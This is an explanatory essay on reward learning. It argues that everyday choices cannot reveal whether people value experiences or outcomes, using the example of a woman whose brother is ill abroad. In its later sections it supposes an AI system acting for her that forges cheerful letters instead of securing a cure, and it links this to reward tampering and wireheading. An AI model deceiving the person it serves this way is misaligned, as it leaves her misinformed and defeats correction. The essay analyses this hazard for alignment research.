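# Why everyday behaviour cannot show whether people value experiences or outcomes

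## What does it mean for a human reward to be about experiences or about outcomes?

Inverse reinforcement learning and related methods infer what people want from what they choose. They describe a person's wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, and look for the rule that best explains the person's choices as attempts to make the total large. The numbers may depend on how things are in the world, on how the world seems and feels to the person choosing, or on both. In everyday life the two mostly change together, so it is easy to overlook that they are different things to want.

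Suppose a woman called Ana has a brother who is ill in another country. She can pay for his medicine, but she learns how he is only by letter. She pays, he recovers, and she is relieved when he writes to tell her. Ana now has a healthy brother and also believes that he is healthy. Did she want him to be well, or did she want to believe that he was? She may never have had reason to ask herself. Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they like, raises the same question about a whole life. Ana's case is easier to write down because it involves only one fact and one source of news.

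### Rewards and the choices that reveal them

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual setup, in which an agent interacts with an environment over a series of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. The state is everything about the situation, observed or not, that affects the reward or what happens next. For Ana, the actions are sending the money and keeping it, the observations are letters, and the state includes the condition of her brother's lungs, which she never sees.

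In an engineered system, somebody writes down the reward function. For a person, a reward function is a way to explain behaviour, and using one does not assume that anything in Ana's head measures reward. Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the word "reward" came from research on animal behaviour, where it meant a scale of how good an action is.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified a problem that IRL still has, which they called degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. That set always includes any function that gives every situation the same reward, because all behaviours are then equally good.

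Learning from pairwise preferences uses people's judgements instead of their actions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program, each one to two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network, called a reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the program then trained on the network's predictions as its reward. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody knew how to write a reward by hand. Developers of language models train their reward models on pairs of written answers.

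To get from rewards to choices, both methods commonly use one formula. Let $C$ be the set of options and $r(c)$ the reward of option $c$, or its expected reward where the result is uncertain. The probability that the person picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

This is the softmax model of choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and $\beta = 1$, she picks the better one with probability 73 per cent if its reward is one unit higher, and 88 per cent if it is two units higher. Only differences in reward matter, because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every reward does not change the probabilities.

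*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats IRL and pairwise comparison as cases of this model. $C$ contains the two clips in a comparison, while in a demonstration it contains every course of action the person could have taken, and she chooses one by taking it. A learner can then apply Bayes's rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function, meaning its probability before the data come in, by the probability the formula gives to the observed choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

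The formula has known faults. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls it the default model of stochastic choice in RL and derives it from a few axioms. The central axiom requires that the odds between two actions not depend on what other options are available, and it fails when some of the options are near-duplicates. If Ana is exactly indifferent between paying and not paying, the formula gives her a one-half chance of paying. If she can also send the same money through a second bank, that chance rises to two-thirds, though nothing she cares about has changed. Pitis proposes the axioms to guide the design of agents, not to describe people. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the formula for people by assuming that one answer in ten is random, since people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points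 out that reward learning also generally assumes that people have full information, which Ana lacks.

Fixing all these problems still wouldn't settle what $r$ is about, because $r$ can be any function, whether of Ana's state of mind or of the condition of her brother's lungs.

### Outcomes, and three sorts of experience

An outcome-based reward depends on the state of the world outside the person's mind, whether or not she learns of it. If Ana's reward is outcome-based, it goes up when her brother recovers, even if his letter never arrives.

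In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) describes his dogs' happiness as one of the things he acts for. The dogs are out of sight as he writes, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen because he cannot hear them. He judges their happiness from a mental model of the world, built from past observations. He adds that he will act to avoid delusions about the dogs, since he needs an accurate model to look after them. This introspection illustrates what an outcome-based motive would be like, but it doesn't prove that Hibbard has one.

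An experience-based reward depends only on the person's own sensations, feelings or beliefs. The dogs' happiness therefore counts as an outcome for Hibbard, because the dogs are the ones who experience it. An outcome-based reward can also be about oneself. For example, a man may want his colleagues really to respect him, and not be satisfied with merely believing that they do.

The crudest experience-based reward depends only on raw sensations. For Ana, these would be the marks she sees on the paper, however she interprets them. Few people would describe themselves this way, but RL often defines reward like this mathematically. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) formalises goals as preferences over histories of observations and actions, and Christiano and colleagues write their learned reward as a function of an observation and an action, not of a hidden state. Hibbard recounts that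 Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets such an agent alter its own observations before receiving them. They argued that an ordinary reward-seeking agent would use the box because it can deliver the maximum reward at every step, which the world usually cannot. Hibbard says their arguments fall short of complete proofs.

The version in which reward is based on felt pleasure has the longest history. In *Thoughts and Players*, Molnar and Loewenstein (2022) trace it to Jeremy Bentham, who introduced utility to economics as a balance of pleasure and pain. The sources of pleasure and pain he listed include the senses and privation, but most are mental, such as memory, imagination, expectation, relief and a good reputation. On this version, Ana pays for the relief the letter brings, and a drug with the same effect would do as well. Hibbard mentions the extreme case of rats that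 neglected to eat so they could keep activating a wire to their brains' pleasure centres.

A reward for experiences is hardest to distinguish from a reward for outcomes when it depends on what a person believes. Standard economics treats beliefs as estimates that are valuable only for making good choices. Molnar and Loewenstein describe newer work on belief-based utility, which people derive directly from holding beliefs, "whether or not they are accurate". They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that people consume in thought things that are not present, such as "the health of our children". Beliefs and feelings are separate sources of reward, even though beliefs cause feelings. In studies that Molnar and Loewenstein cite, hope and dread depended on how good or bad the prospect was and hardly at all on how probable it was. A reward based on pleasure might therefore barely change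 when the odds of recovery change, while a reward based on belief would fully reflect the new odds.

The table shows how each version would score four situations.

| Situation | Sensations | Pleasure | Beliefs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is ill; a forged letter brings good news and Ana believes it | high | high | high | low |
| He is ill; the same letter comes and Ana knows it for a forgery | high | low | low | low |
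| He is ill and Ana knows it; a drug lifts her mood | low | high | low | low |
| He is well; his letter goes astray and Ana fears the worst | low | low | low | high |

Reward on beliefs has a simple formula. Let $b$ be Ana's belief state, the probabilities that she assigns to the possible states of the world given what she has observed. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward of a belief state as the average of the rewards of the world states, weighted by belief (leaving the action out):

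$$r_b(b) = \sum_s b(s)\, r(s)$$

If $r$ is 1 when her brother is well and 0 when he is ill, then $r_b$ is the probability Ana assigns to his being well. If she cared only about outcomes, she would use the same expression, because she would still have only her beliefs to reason with. The two cases differ in which beliefs go into it. Suppose Ana could arrange to receive a stream of cheerful forged letters and then forget having arranged it. If she cares about her brother's health, she judges the plan by her current belief that forgeries won't improve it, whereas if she cares about her beliefs, she judges the plan by what she will believe once the letters come.

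### Experiences are part of the world

The phrase "the state of the world" can mislead here. Ana is part of the world, so a complete description of its state includes her moods and beliefs. Every reward discussed so far is then a function of the state, including the one on raw sensations. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this explicit. A principal looks at the state $s$ and issues a reward $u(s)$. The agent receives $d_s(u(s))$, where $d_s$ is a "self-delusion function" that represents any corruption of the signal on the way. The function has the subscript $s$ because the corruption is part of the state, just as an agent's having rigged its sensor to always show 1 is a fact about the world.

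The definition therefore needs to divide the state into two parts, $s = (x, m)$, where $m$ is everything about Ana's mind and $x$ is everything else. Her reward is experience-based if it depends only on $m$, so that $R(x, m) = R(x', m)$ for every $x$, $x'$ and $m$. It gives weight to outcomes if some change in $x$ alone changes the reward. For example, her reward gives weight to outcomes if it depends on whether her brother recovered, even when her inner life is the same in both cases, down to the last sensation, until the day she dies.

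People will disagree about exactly where a mind ends. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* similarly separates the external environment from a person's "cognitive state", and acknowledges that the boundaries among preferences, values, beliefs and bodily urges are hotly debated. But Ana's brother's lungs are outside her mind on any of these views.

Nothing forces a person to one end or the other. A mixed reward puts a weight on each part:

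$$R(x, m) = w\,R_{\text{out}}(x) + (1 - w)\,R_{\text{exp}}(m)$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1, and both parts on the same scale, since otherwise the weight means nothing. Economists have models with this shape. Molnar and Loewenstein describe one by Akerlof and Dickens in which fully informed workers in a dangerous trade may choose to believe that accidents are rare. The belief spares them fear, and it costs them safety, because they take fewer precautions. Both the fear and the injuries count. Sharot, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Why and when beliefs change*, likewise propose that a belief has internal payoffs, such as good or bad feelings, and external ones, such as money gained or lost, and that only some of these depend on the belief being accurate.

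The weight a person gives to experiences versus outcomes can also differ from one topic to another. Hibbard minds being wrong about the dogs, but he doesn't mind that films show him things that never happened, because he keeps make-believe separate from his model of the real world.

### Cheap letters and expensive cures

As long as Ana acts for herself and can only send money, the value of $w$ may have little effect on what she does. It matters more once a capable system acts for her, using a reward function inferred from her behaviour. Such a system might be able to find her brother a better hospital, or to forge letters in his handwriting. Molnar and Loewenstein observe that changing reality often takes effort, while changing beliefs is, at least in principle, "trivially easy".

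The mixed reward shows how the temptation scales. Let each part be worth 1 when things are good and 0 when they are bad, and let the cure cost $k$ and the forgery $f$, in the same units. A cure makes her brother well and, by way of an honest letter, makes Ana believe it, so it yields $1 - k$. A forgery that she believes yields only the experience part, $(1 - w) - f$. The forgery comes out ahead whenever

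$$k - f > w$$

that is, whenever the saving exceeds the weight on outcomes. With $w = 0$ any saving is enough. A modest positive weight doesn't remove the problem, because it only sets the price at which the system switches to forging. With $w = 1$ a forgery costs something and earns nothing, so the system would sooner do nothing at all.

The forged letters resemble reward tampering, a hazard discussed by Leike and colleagues in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward, for instance with the observations that a reward model uses. They judged the examples known in 2018 somewhat contrived. In Ana's case, the system interferes with a person's observations, and it needs access only to her post, not to its own machinery.

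A mistake about what a reward depends on can do more harm than being unable to observe those things. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports an experiment on a robot feeding task. When the reward model could observe every feature the preferences depended on, the resulting robot policy succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time. When some of those features were hidden, the success rate fell to 4.0 per cent. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time with the same features hidden, so the robot needed them to learn the right reward but not to do the task. This was a single simulated task, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere, but for a system that sees only Ana's post, her brother's lungs are the same kind of hidden feature.

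A system can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Ana's brother is past help and she wants peace of mind. A system that assumed her reward was purely about outcomes would spend her savings on a treatment with a tiny chance of working, and would forward every piece of bad news from the hospital so that she could make decisions with accurate information.

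## Why do both kinds of reward fit the same everyday choices?

Ana's everyday choices don't show whether her reward is about experiences or outcomes, no matter how many the system sees, so it can't use them to avoid both mistakes. We can show why with a few lines of algebra.

### Building the rival reward

Let $s$ be a complete situation, including Ana's state of mind, and let $e = f(s)$ be her experience in it. In the earlier notation, $s = (x, m)$ and $f$ picks out $m$. A situation covers the whole course of events, from her payment to her brother's last letter, so delays in the post do not affect the argument.

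Let $D$ be the set of all situations that Ana's options could have led to, including the options she turned down. Suppose that tracking holds throughout $D$. The algebra requires only that $f$ never gives the same experience for two situations that she values differently. If her brother's recovery matters to her, her experience when he recovers must differ from her experience when he doesn't, and honest letters ensure that it does. $f$ can give the same experience for situations that she values equally. For example, she will never find out which nurse gave him his pills, but she doesn't mind which one it was.

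Now take any outcome-based reward $R_W$, and give each experience the reward of the situation that produces it:

$$R_E(e) = R_W(s) \quad \text{for any } s \text{ in } D \text{ with } f(s) = e$$

Situations that produce the same experience all have the same reward, so the definition assigns only one reward to each experience. $R_E$ is an experience-based reward because $e$ is its only input, and it equals $R_W$ in every situation in $D$. If $R_W$ scores her brother's health, $R_E$ scores her belief that he is healthy.

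In the softmax model, the probability of a choice depends only on the rewards of the options. Suppose a healthy brother is worth 3 units to Ana and a sick one 0, and medicine that costs her 1 unit raises his chance of recovery from 30 to 80 per cent. Buying the medicine is worth $0.8 \times 3 - 1 = 1.4$ and keeping the money is worth $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$, so with $\beta = 1$ she buys it with probability 0.62. If she instead cares only about what she will believe, every number in the calculation stays the same. Because the letters are honest, buying the medicine gives her an 80 per cent chance of believing that he is well.

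A learner that compares the two rewards by Bayes's rule multiplies its prior odds by one factor for each choice $c_i$ from a set of options $C_i$:

$$\frac{P(R_W \mid \text{data})}{P(R_E \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(R_W)}{P(R_E)} \times \prod_i \frac{P(c_i \mid R_W, C_i)}{P(c_i \mid R_E, C_i)}$$

Every likelihood ratio in the product is 1, so the learner's odds stay the same however many choices it observes. Enough data will overwhelm the prior in many statistical problems, but Skalse (2025) notes in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this does not happen in partially identifiable models, where data can only narrow the answer to a set of possibilities.

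The argument uses nothing special about the softmax formula. It works for any model in which the probability of a choice depends on the rewards of the options, so a more realistic account of human error would leave the tie in place, and having to guess how rational Ana is only adds a further unknown. The argument also covers mixtures. Inside $D$,

$$w\,R_W(s) + (1 - w)\,R_E(f(s)) = R_W(s)$$

for every $w$, so Ana behaves the same way whatever weight she puts on the outcome. That weight set the saving at which a system acting for her would switch from cures to forgeries, and her ordinary choices contain no information about it.

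The construction doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose Ana pays extra for an express letter with news about her brother's lungs that she can't act on. Getting the news sooner doesn't affect his health, so a reward for his health alone can't explain why she pays extra, but a reward for her peace of mind can. Everyday choices may therefore show that people give some weight to experiences, but as long as tracking holds, they can't show that people give any weight to outcomes.

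### The options she turned down

Tracking must be checked for the options a person declined as well as for the situations that actually came about. The softmax formula has every available option in its denominator, so a declined option can provide evidence about what the person values even when everything that followed was ordinary.

Suppose a cousin offers Ana an alternative to paying for the medicine. He will forge a cheerful letter free of charge, and she will believe it and forget that she agreed to the plan. On the outcome-based reward, the plan is worth 0.9, since her brother still has a 30 per cent chance of recovering untreated. On the experience-based reward, it is worth the full 3. This value needs no new assumption, because the experience of believing he is well, with her money still in the bank, already occurs in $D$ when he recovers by himself. Ana refuses and buys the medicine.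 That choice had a probability of 0.62 under the outcome-based reward and 0.17 under the experience-based reward, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the outcome-based reward by about 3.7.

A learner that saw only the payment and the honest letter that followed would probably list her options as paying and not paying. It would then give her choice a probability of 0.62 under both rewards, so the choice would not help it tell them apart. Freedman, Shah and Dragan, cited by Skalse, found that mistakes about which options a person had can sometimes be catastrophic for reward inference.

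The mathematics of IRL leads to the same conclusion. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that when a person always chooses optimally, an observer can't rule out almost any reward for the situations she could reach but never does, provided that the steps leading there would not have been better than the ones she took.

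Still, a refusal is weak evidence unless Ana seriously considered the offer and expected the forgery to fool her. If she thought she would see through it, both rewards would lead her to refuse. Most people rarely get an offer like this that they believe would work.

### What one separating choice is worth

A choice like the cousin's offer is a separating choice, because the two kinds of reward lead to different predictions about it. A learner needs surprisingly few of them. Suppose one hypothesis gives a certain choice a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.5, and the first is true. When the person makes that choice, the odds grow by a factor of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. One time in ten she does the opposite, and the odds shrink by a factor of $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. Logarithms turn these factors into amounts that add up, and the average gain per choice is

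$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

where a nat is the amount of evidence that multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$ nats, and so about eight such choices.

Eight choices is the average needed to reach 20 to 1, and luck matters a good deal with so few. If all eight go the expected way, which happens 43 per cent of the time, the odds reach 110 to 1. If one goes the other way, the odds are 12 to 1, and if two do, they are barely better than even. After twenty choices, the odds would be at least 20 to 1 about 87 per cent of the time. A learner that began with odds of 20 to 1 against the true hypothesis would need about sixteen choices on average to reach 20 to 1 in its favour.

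The choices also have to be independent, meaning that nothing except the reward pushes them all the same way. If Ana refuses her cousin eight times because she can't stand him, the last seven refusals add almost no evidence. Each choice also provides much less evidence as the two predictions get closer. If the probabilities were 0.62 and 0.60, the average gain would be 0.0008 nats per choice and the learner would need about 3,600 choices, while if they were equal, no number of choices would be enough.

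### Ambiguities that do no harm

Researchers have known since the start of inverse reinforcement learning that behaviour does not fully determine the reward function, and most of the resulting ambiguities are harmless.

The extreme case is the constant reward function, under which any behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell dealt with such cases by choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. The softmax model excludes constant rewards more directly, because under it someone with a constant reward would pick all her options equally often. Neither remedy helps with Ana, because $R_W$ and $R_E$ agree on the value of every option in $D$. They therefore separate her behaviour from its alternatives equally sharply and lead to the same choice frequencies.

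Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank, and neither does adding a constant to every reward. In the softmax formula, multiplying the rewards has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that number. A system that got either the constant or the scale wrong would still correctly identify which option Ana prefers.

Potential shaping is a less obvious change. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. It starts from a function $\Phi$ that assigns some number to each state, and it changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ as follows:

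$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here a state is the situation at a single step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, and $\Phi$ is 10 when Ana has just sent the money and 0 otherwise. The extra terms give her 9 on the step into that state and take away 10 on the step out. That loss is worth 9 after one step's discounting, so the two cancel. Over a whole course of events, the extra terms change her total discounted reward by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, whatever she does. A learner might therefore conclude that Ana loves sending money but hates having sent it. That would be wrong about her psychology, but it would give the right choices in any environment with the same discount factor.

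Choices are hard to interpret because each one reflects both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the future it leads to. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) considers a person who chooses by a version of the softmax rule. It shows that for any future values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed behaviour with those values. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten states and three actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find. The probabilities of the three actions must add up to one, so each state supplies only two independent numbers. That makes 20 in all, which leaves 10 numbers free.

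Cao and colleagues also found that the learner can recover the reward function up to an added constant if it observes a person acting on the same reward in two environments that differ enough in what the actions lead to, or in how heavily the person discounts the future.

This method can't settle Ana's case as long as the letters stay honest. By watching her before and after the price of the medicine doubles, or before and after a better hospital opens near her brother, the learner could find out how much of her reward comes from sending money and how much from what follows. But $R_W(s)$ and $R_E(f(s))$ are the same number in every situation that either environment contains, so recovering that number doesn't show which of the two rewards she has. Cao and colleagues point out that observers get no information about a person's actions in states she can never reach, and so can't identify the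 reward there. A second environment helps with Ana only if it contains situations in which her beliefs differ from the facts.

### Why this ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. An ambiguity is harmless for an application if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result for whatever the application needs, such as the best course of action. By this test, most of the common kinds of data are good enough for finding the best behaviour in the environment the data came from.

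The outcome-experience gap is an example of what Skalse and colleagues call a mask, in which two reward functions agree everywhere except on a certain set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to another. Neither softmax behaviour nor softmax comparisons between whole courses of events can determine the reward on transitions that can't occur in the environment. $R_W$ and $R_E$ are such a pair because they differ only outside $D$. If a system can only send Ana's money when she would have sent it, choosing the wrong reward has no consequences. Once the system can forge letters, it can reach situations outside $D$, where the two rewards favour different actions.

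Unlike potential shaping, a mask has no natural limit. Skalse and colleagues write that if the reachable states of the new environment are very different from those of the old one, no guarantee is possible, and what the system has learned about the new states depends mostly on its inductive bias. Inductive bias is whatever makes a system prefer one of several hypotheses that fit equally well.

They prove that much smaller changes can cause the same problem. Under their definition, a reward may depend on the state that an action leads to, so a person's choices reveal only the average reward over the possible results. Sending the money leads to recovery 80 per cent of the time. A reward of 3 for recovery and 0 for failure therefore averages 2.4, as does a reward of 2.4 for either result, or of 0 for recovery and 12 for failure. Ana's choices with this medicine cannot distinguish between the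 three. If a better medicine works 95 per cent of the time, the averages become 2.85, 2.4 and 0.6, so under the third reward the improvement makes sending money much less attractive. By the theorem, for any action whose effects have changed and any value, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment.

This theorem requires that the reward can depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the ambiguity disappears. The tie between $R_W$ and $R_E$ remains, because both can be functions of the current state alone. The model of Skalse and colleagues also assumes that the person observes the state of the environment and so is never deceived, which means that a reward for true beliefs and a reward for facts can't differ within it. The model therefore leaves out Ana's problem, which arises because she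 can't see her brother.

Whether this matters depends on what the learner is for. Skalse remarks that a system using inverse reinforcement learning only to imitate someone needn't infer her real preferences, but one meant to understand her motives must. Cao and colleagues draw a parallel with economics, where Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy does, so forecasts based on their old habits may fail. To predict what people will do under a new policy, an economist needs to know the specific rewards they face. Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, start from the same problem, that rewards that explain the same demonstrations may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

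One response is to let the system make mistakes and have the person correct them. Amin, Jiang and Singh study an agent that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises her by acting worse than she would have, she shows it what it should have done, and the aim is to keep the number of surprises low. For most errors, this seems a sensible way to collect the missing evidence. Forged letters are an exception, because a forgery that works doesn't surprise anyone. Ana would have no reason to correct the system, so it would look as if she approved.

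### Bounds on behaviour in new conditions

Observers who can't identify an agent's motives may still be able to rule out some of the things it could do. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how far this is possible. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to anything that maximises expected utility according to a causal model of its surroundings. It assumes that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where they observe it, and that observers see both its decisions and the resulting utility.

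In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Two different causal models produce identical records for both treatments. Then the patients start taking another drug, which holds everyone's blood pressure at one value. According to one model, A now works for 80 per cent of patients and B for 20 per cent. According to the other, A works for 40 per cent and B for 80. Observers who don't know which model the system has learned can't predict which treatment it will choose. The records narrow A's advantage in the system's model to between −0.4 and 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, but that range includes zero, so the system could still choose either treatment.

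Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which observers can exclude at least one decision after a known change of this sort. The condition is easier to meet if the new circumstances were already common in the records, and records from several environments tighten the bounds. If the observers know that something about the environment will change but not how, they can exclude nothing, whatever the records contain.

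People who watch Ana know less than these observers, because they never see her reward. The closest case in Bellot and colleagues' paper is one where the agent has adopted a proxy, a goal that correlates with the observed utility but differs from it. Ana's belief that her brother is well would be a proxy for his being well. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the real goal, there are no bounds. In the medical example, Bellot and colleagues suppose that the system's own measure of health is correct for at least 90 per cent of the patients who are really healthy. The possible advantage of A then runs from −0.64 to 0.82. Raising the 90 per cent to 100 in their formula narrows this range only to between −0.6 and 0.8, so even a proxy that never missed a healthy patient in the records would leave the choice of treatment open.

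## Do everyday mistakes and false beliefs tell them apart?

The match between Ana's two possible rewards depended on honest letters, but real letters often mislead. A neighbour writes that her brother looks much better when he is getting worse, or a gloomy letter posted in March arrives in May, after he has recovered. People are often wrong about health, money and one another. It seems to follow that any large record of their choices contains thousands of cases in which experience and outcome differ, and that a learner with access to the hospital's files could find those cases and see whether people act for the experience or the outcome.

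The plan fails because people act on what they believe. Suppose Ana's brother is dying, but she has heard nothing and thinks he is well. She does exactly what she would do if he were well. The learner knows she is mistaken, but her behaviour still fits both rewards equally well. The choices she made before the letter came don't help either, though showing why takes some algebra.

### The average of her future beliefs

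The earlier construction gave each experience the reward of the situation that produces it. This doesn't work when letters are unreliable, because the same letter can arrive whether her brother is well or ill. We can instead use the reward on beliefs from the first section, $r_b(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,R_W(s)$, which averages the outcome-based reward over the situations she thinks she may be in.

Now let $a$ be an action Ana is considering and $o$ the letter that will follow. If she updates by Bayes's rule, she will then assign probability $P(s \mid a, o)$ to each state $s$. Before she acts, the reward she expects from her future beliefs is

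$$\sum_o P(o \mid a) \sum_s P(s \mid a, o)\,R_W(s) = \sum_s R_W(s) \sum_o P(s, o \mid a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,R_W(s)$$

The last expression is the outcome-based reward she expects. By the law of iterated expectations, the average of the beliefs a person expects to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, equals what she believes today. The equality holds for every action, and for every step if the rewards arrive over time, so summing or discounting the rewards preserves it. In any model where the probability of a choice depends on expected rewards, Ana chooses the same way under $r_b$ as under $R_W$.

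Suppose recovery is worth 100 to Ana and continued illness is worth 0. Her brother's chance of recovery is 0.7 with medicine and 0.4 without it, and letters about his condition are correct nine times in ten. Under the outcome-based reward, the medicine is worth $70 - 40 = 30$ before subtracting its price.

To calculate the expected reward on beliefs, we average over the letters she might receive. If she sends medicine, a good letter comes with probability $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ and leaves her 95.5 per cent sure that he is well. A bad letter comes with probability 0.34 and leaves her 20.6 per cent sure. The average is 0.70. Without medicine, a good letter comes with probability 0.42 and leaves her 85.7 per cent sure, a bad one leaves her 6.9 per cent sure, and the average is 0.40. The medicine is again worth 30. One letter in ten is wrong, but she allows for that when deciding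 how much to trust them.

Engineers rely on this equality. A robot that can't see exactly where it is has to plan with probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe a standard method, which scores each belief state by $r_b$ and looks for the plan with the highest total. They concede that this reward looks strange, because the robot seems to earn it "for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the component that updates the robot's beliefs uses a correct model of its sensors and surroundings, so the beliefs match the true odds, and the best plan for the beliefs is also the best plan for the world. In their example, a robot in a corridor of four squares starts out unsure which of three identical-looking squares it occupies. After it moves east twice without seeing the goal, the probability that it is at the east end rises from 0.333 to 0.736. If its designers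 rewarded that probability, the robot would still have to move east to earn the reward, because it can't change the component that updates its beliefs.

That robot needs a correct model to act well, but Ana's two rewards tie even if she is wrong, because the probabilities in the derivation are her own. Suppose the pharmacist is a fraud and the pills are chalk, so her brother's chance stays at 0.4 whatever she spends. Ana thinks the pills raise his chance to 0.7, so she also expects them to raise her average future belief to 0.7. She values the chalk at 30 under both rewards and is equally likely to buy it under either.

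What can separate the rewards is a mismatch that she foresees when she chooses. Let $\mathrm{E}[b(s) \mid a]$ be the average probability she expects to assign to $s$ after doing $a$. The value of $a$ under the reward on beliefs then exceeds its value under the outcome-based reward by

$$\sum_s R_W(s)\,\big(\mathrm{E}[b(s) \mid a] - P(s \mid a)\big)$$

The bracket is zero for someone who expects her future beliefs to be right on average. A nonzero bracket affects her choice only if it differs between her options. Suppose Ana knows that she always ends up ten percentage points more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. The reward on beliefs then falls by 10 whether or not she sends the medicine, so the medicine is still worth 30.

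### A forgery she knows about in advance

A forged letter creates the right kind of mismatch between experience and outcome. Ana's cousin again offers to forge a letter saying that Ana's brother is well, and Ana will forget that she agreed. She will get no other letter. When she reads the forgery, she will treat it as she would any letter with good news.

| What Ana does | Chance that he is well | Her later belief, on average | Outcome-based reward | Reward on beliefs |
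|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nothing, waits for an honest letter | 0.40 | 0.40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sends medicine, waits for an honest letter | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70 | 70 |
| Accepts the forgery, sends nothing | 0.40 | 0.857 | 40 | 85.7 |
| Accepts the forgery, sends medicine | 0.70 | 0.955 | 70 | 95.5 |

Compared with sending nothing and waiting, the forgery is worth 45.7 under the reward on beliefs and 0 under the outcome-based reward. If she cares about her beliefs, she should prefer the forgery to the medicine, even if both are free.

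Once she has accepted the forgery, sending medicine as well raises her later belief only from 0.857 to 0.955. She would then pay at most 9.7 for the medicine under the reward on beliefs, but still up to 30 under the outcome-based reward. A learner that knew about the forgery could therefore get evidence about her reward from an ordinary purchase, if the price was between those two figures.

Forging a letter is tempting only when letters are usually right. If letters were right half the time, a good one would leave her belief at 0.4, so forging it would be pointless. With these numbers, the forgery beats the medicine only when letters are right more than about 78 per cent of the time. The everyday reliability that hides the difference between the two rewards also makes deception worthwhile.

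The plan works only if Ana forgets the arrangement. If she remembers it, she knows the letter would say he was well whether or not he was, so the letter is no evidence and Bayes's rule leaves her belief at 0.4. The law of iterated expectations also applies here. As long as she remembers everything she did and updates correctly, no arrangement of the letters can raise the average of her future beliefs above the probability she assigns today.

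Forgetting this one forgery may not be enough either. Suppose she forgets it but remembers that she tends to arrange forgeries, and so gives any good letter an even chance of being forged. A good letter then comes with probability 0.95 if he is well and 0.55 if he is ill, so receiving one raises her belief that he is well only to 0.535. The forgery is now worth 13.5 instead of 45.7. If she were certain that she always forges good news, the forgery would be worth nothing.

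People may deceive themselves without planning to. Leahy (2017) defines wishful thinking as choosing to believe what one would like to be true, and notes that a model of it needs some reason to care about beliefs beyond their accuracy and some constraint on which beliefs a person can choose. As evidence that people make such mistakes, he cites Balcetis and Dunning, who argue that monetary rewards influence how people perceive ambiguous information. Suppose Ana reads every smudged letter as good news without realising that she does. She can't take the habit into account when she decides about the medicine, so that decision fits both rewards as well as it did before. A learner that observed how she reads as well as what she buys would have some evidence that good news rewards her in itself, but this wouldn't show whether her brother's health does too.

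### Why a reward on raw sensations does worse

A reward on raw sensations can also match an outcome-based reward for a while. Suppose a good letter is worth 112.5 to Ana and a bad letter −12.5, however she interprets them. Medicine raises the chance of a good letter from 0.42 to 0.66, so it is worth $0.24 \times 125 = 30$, the same as before.

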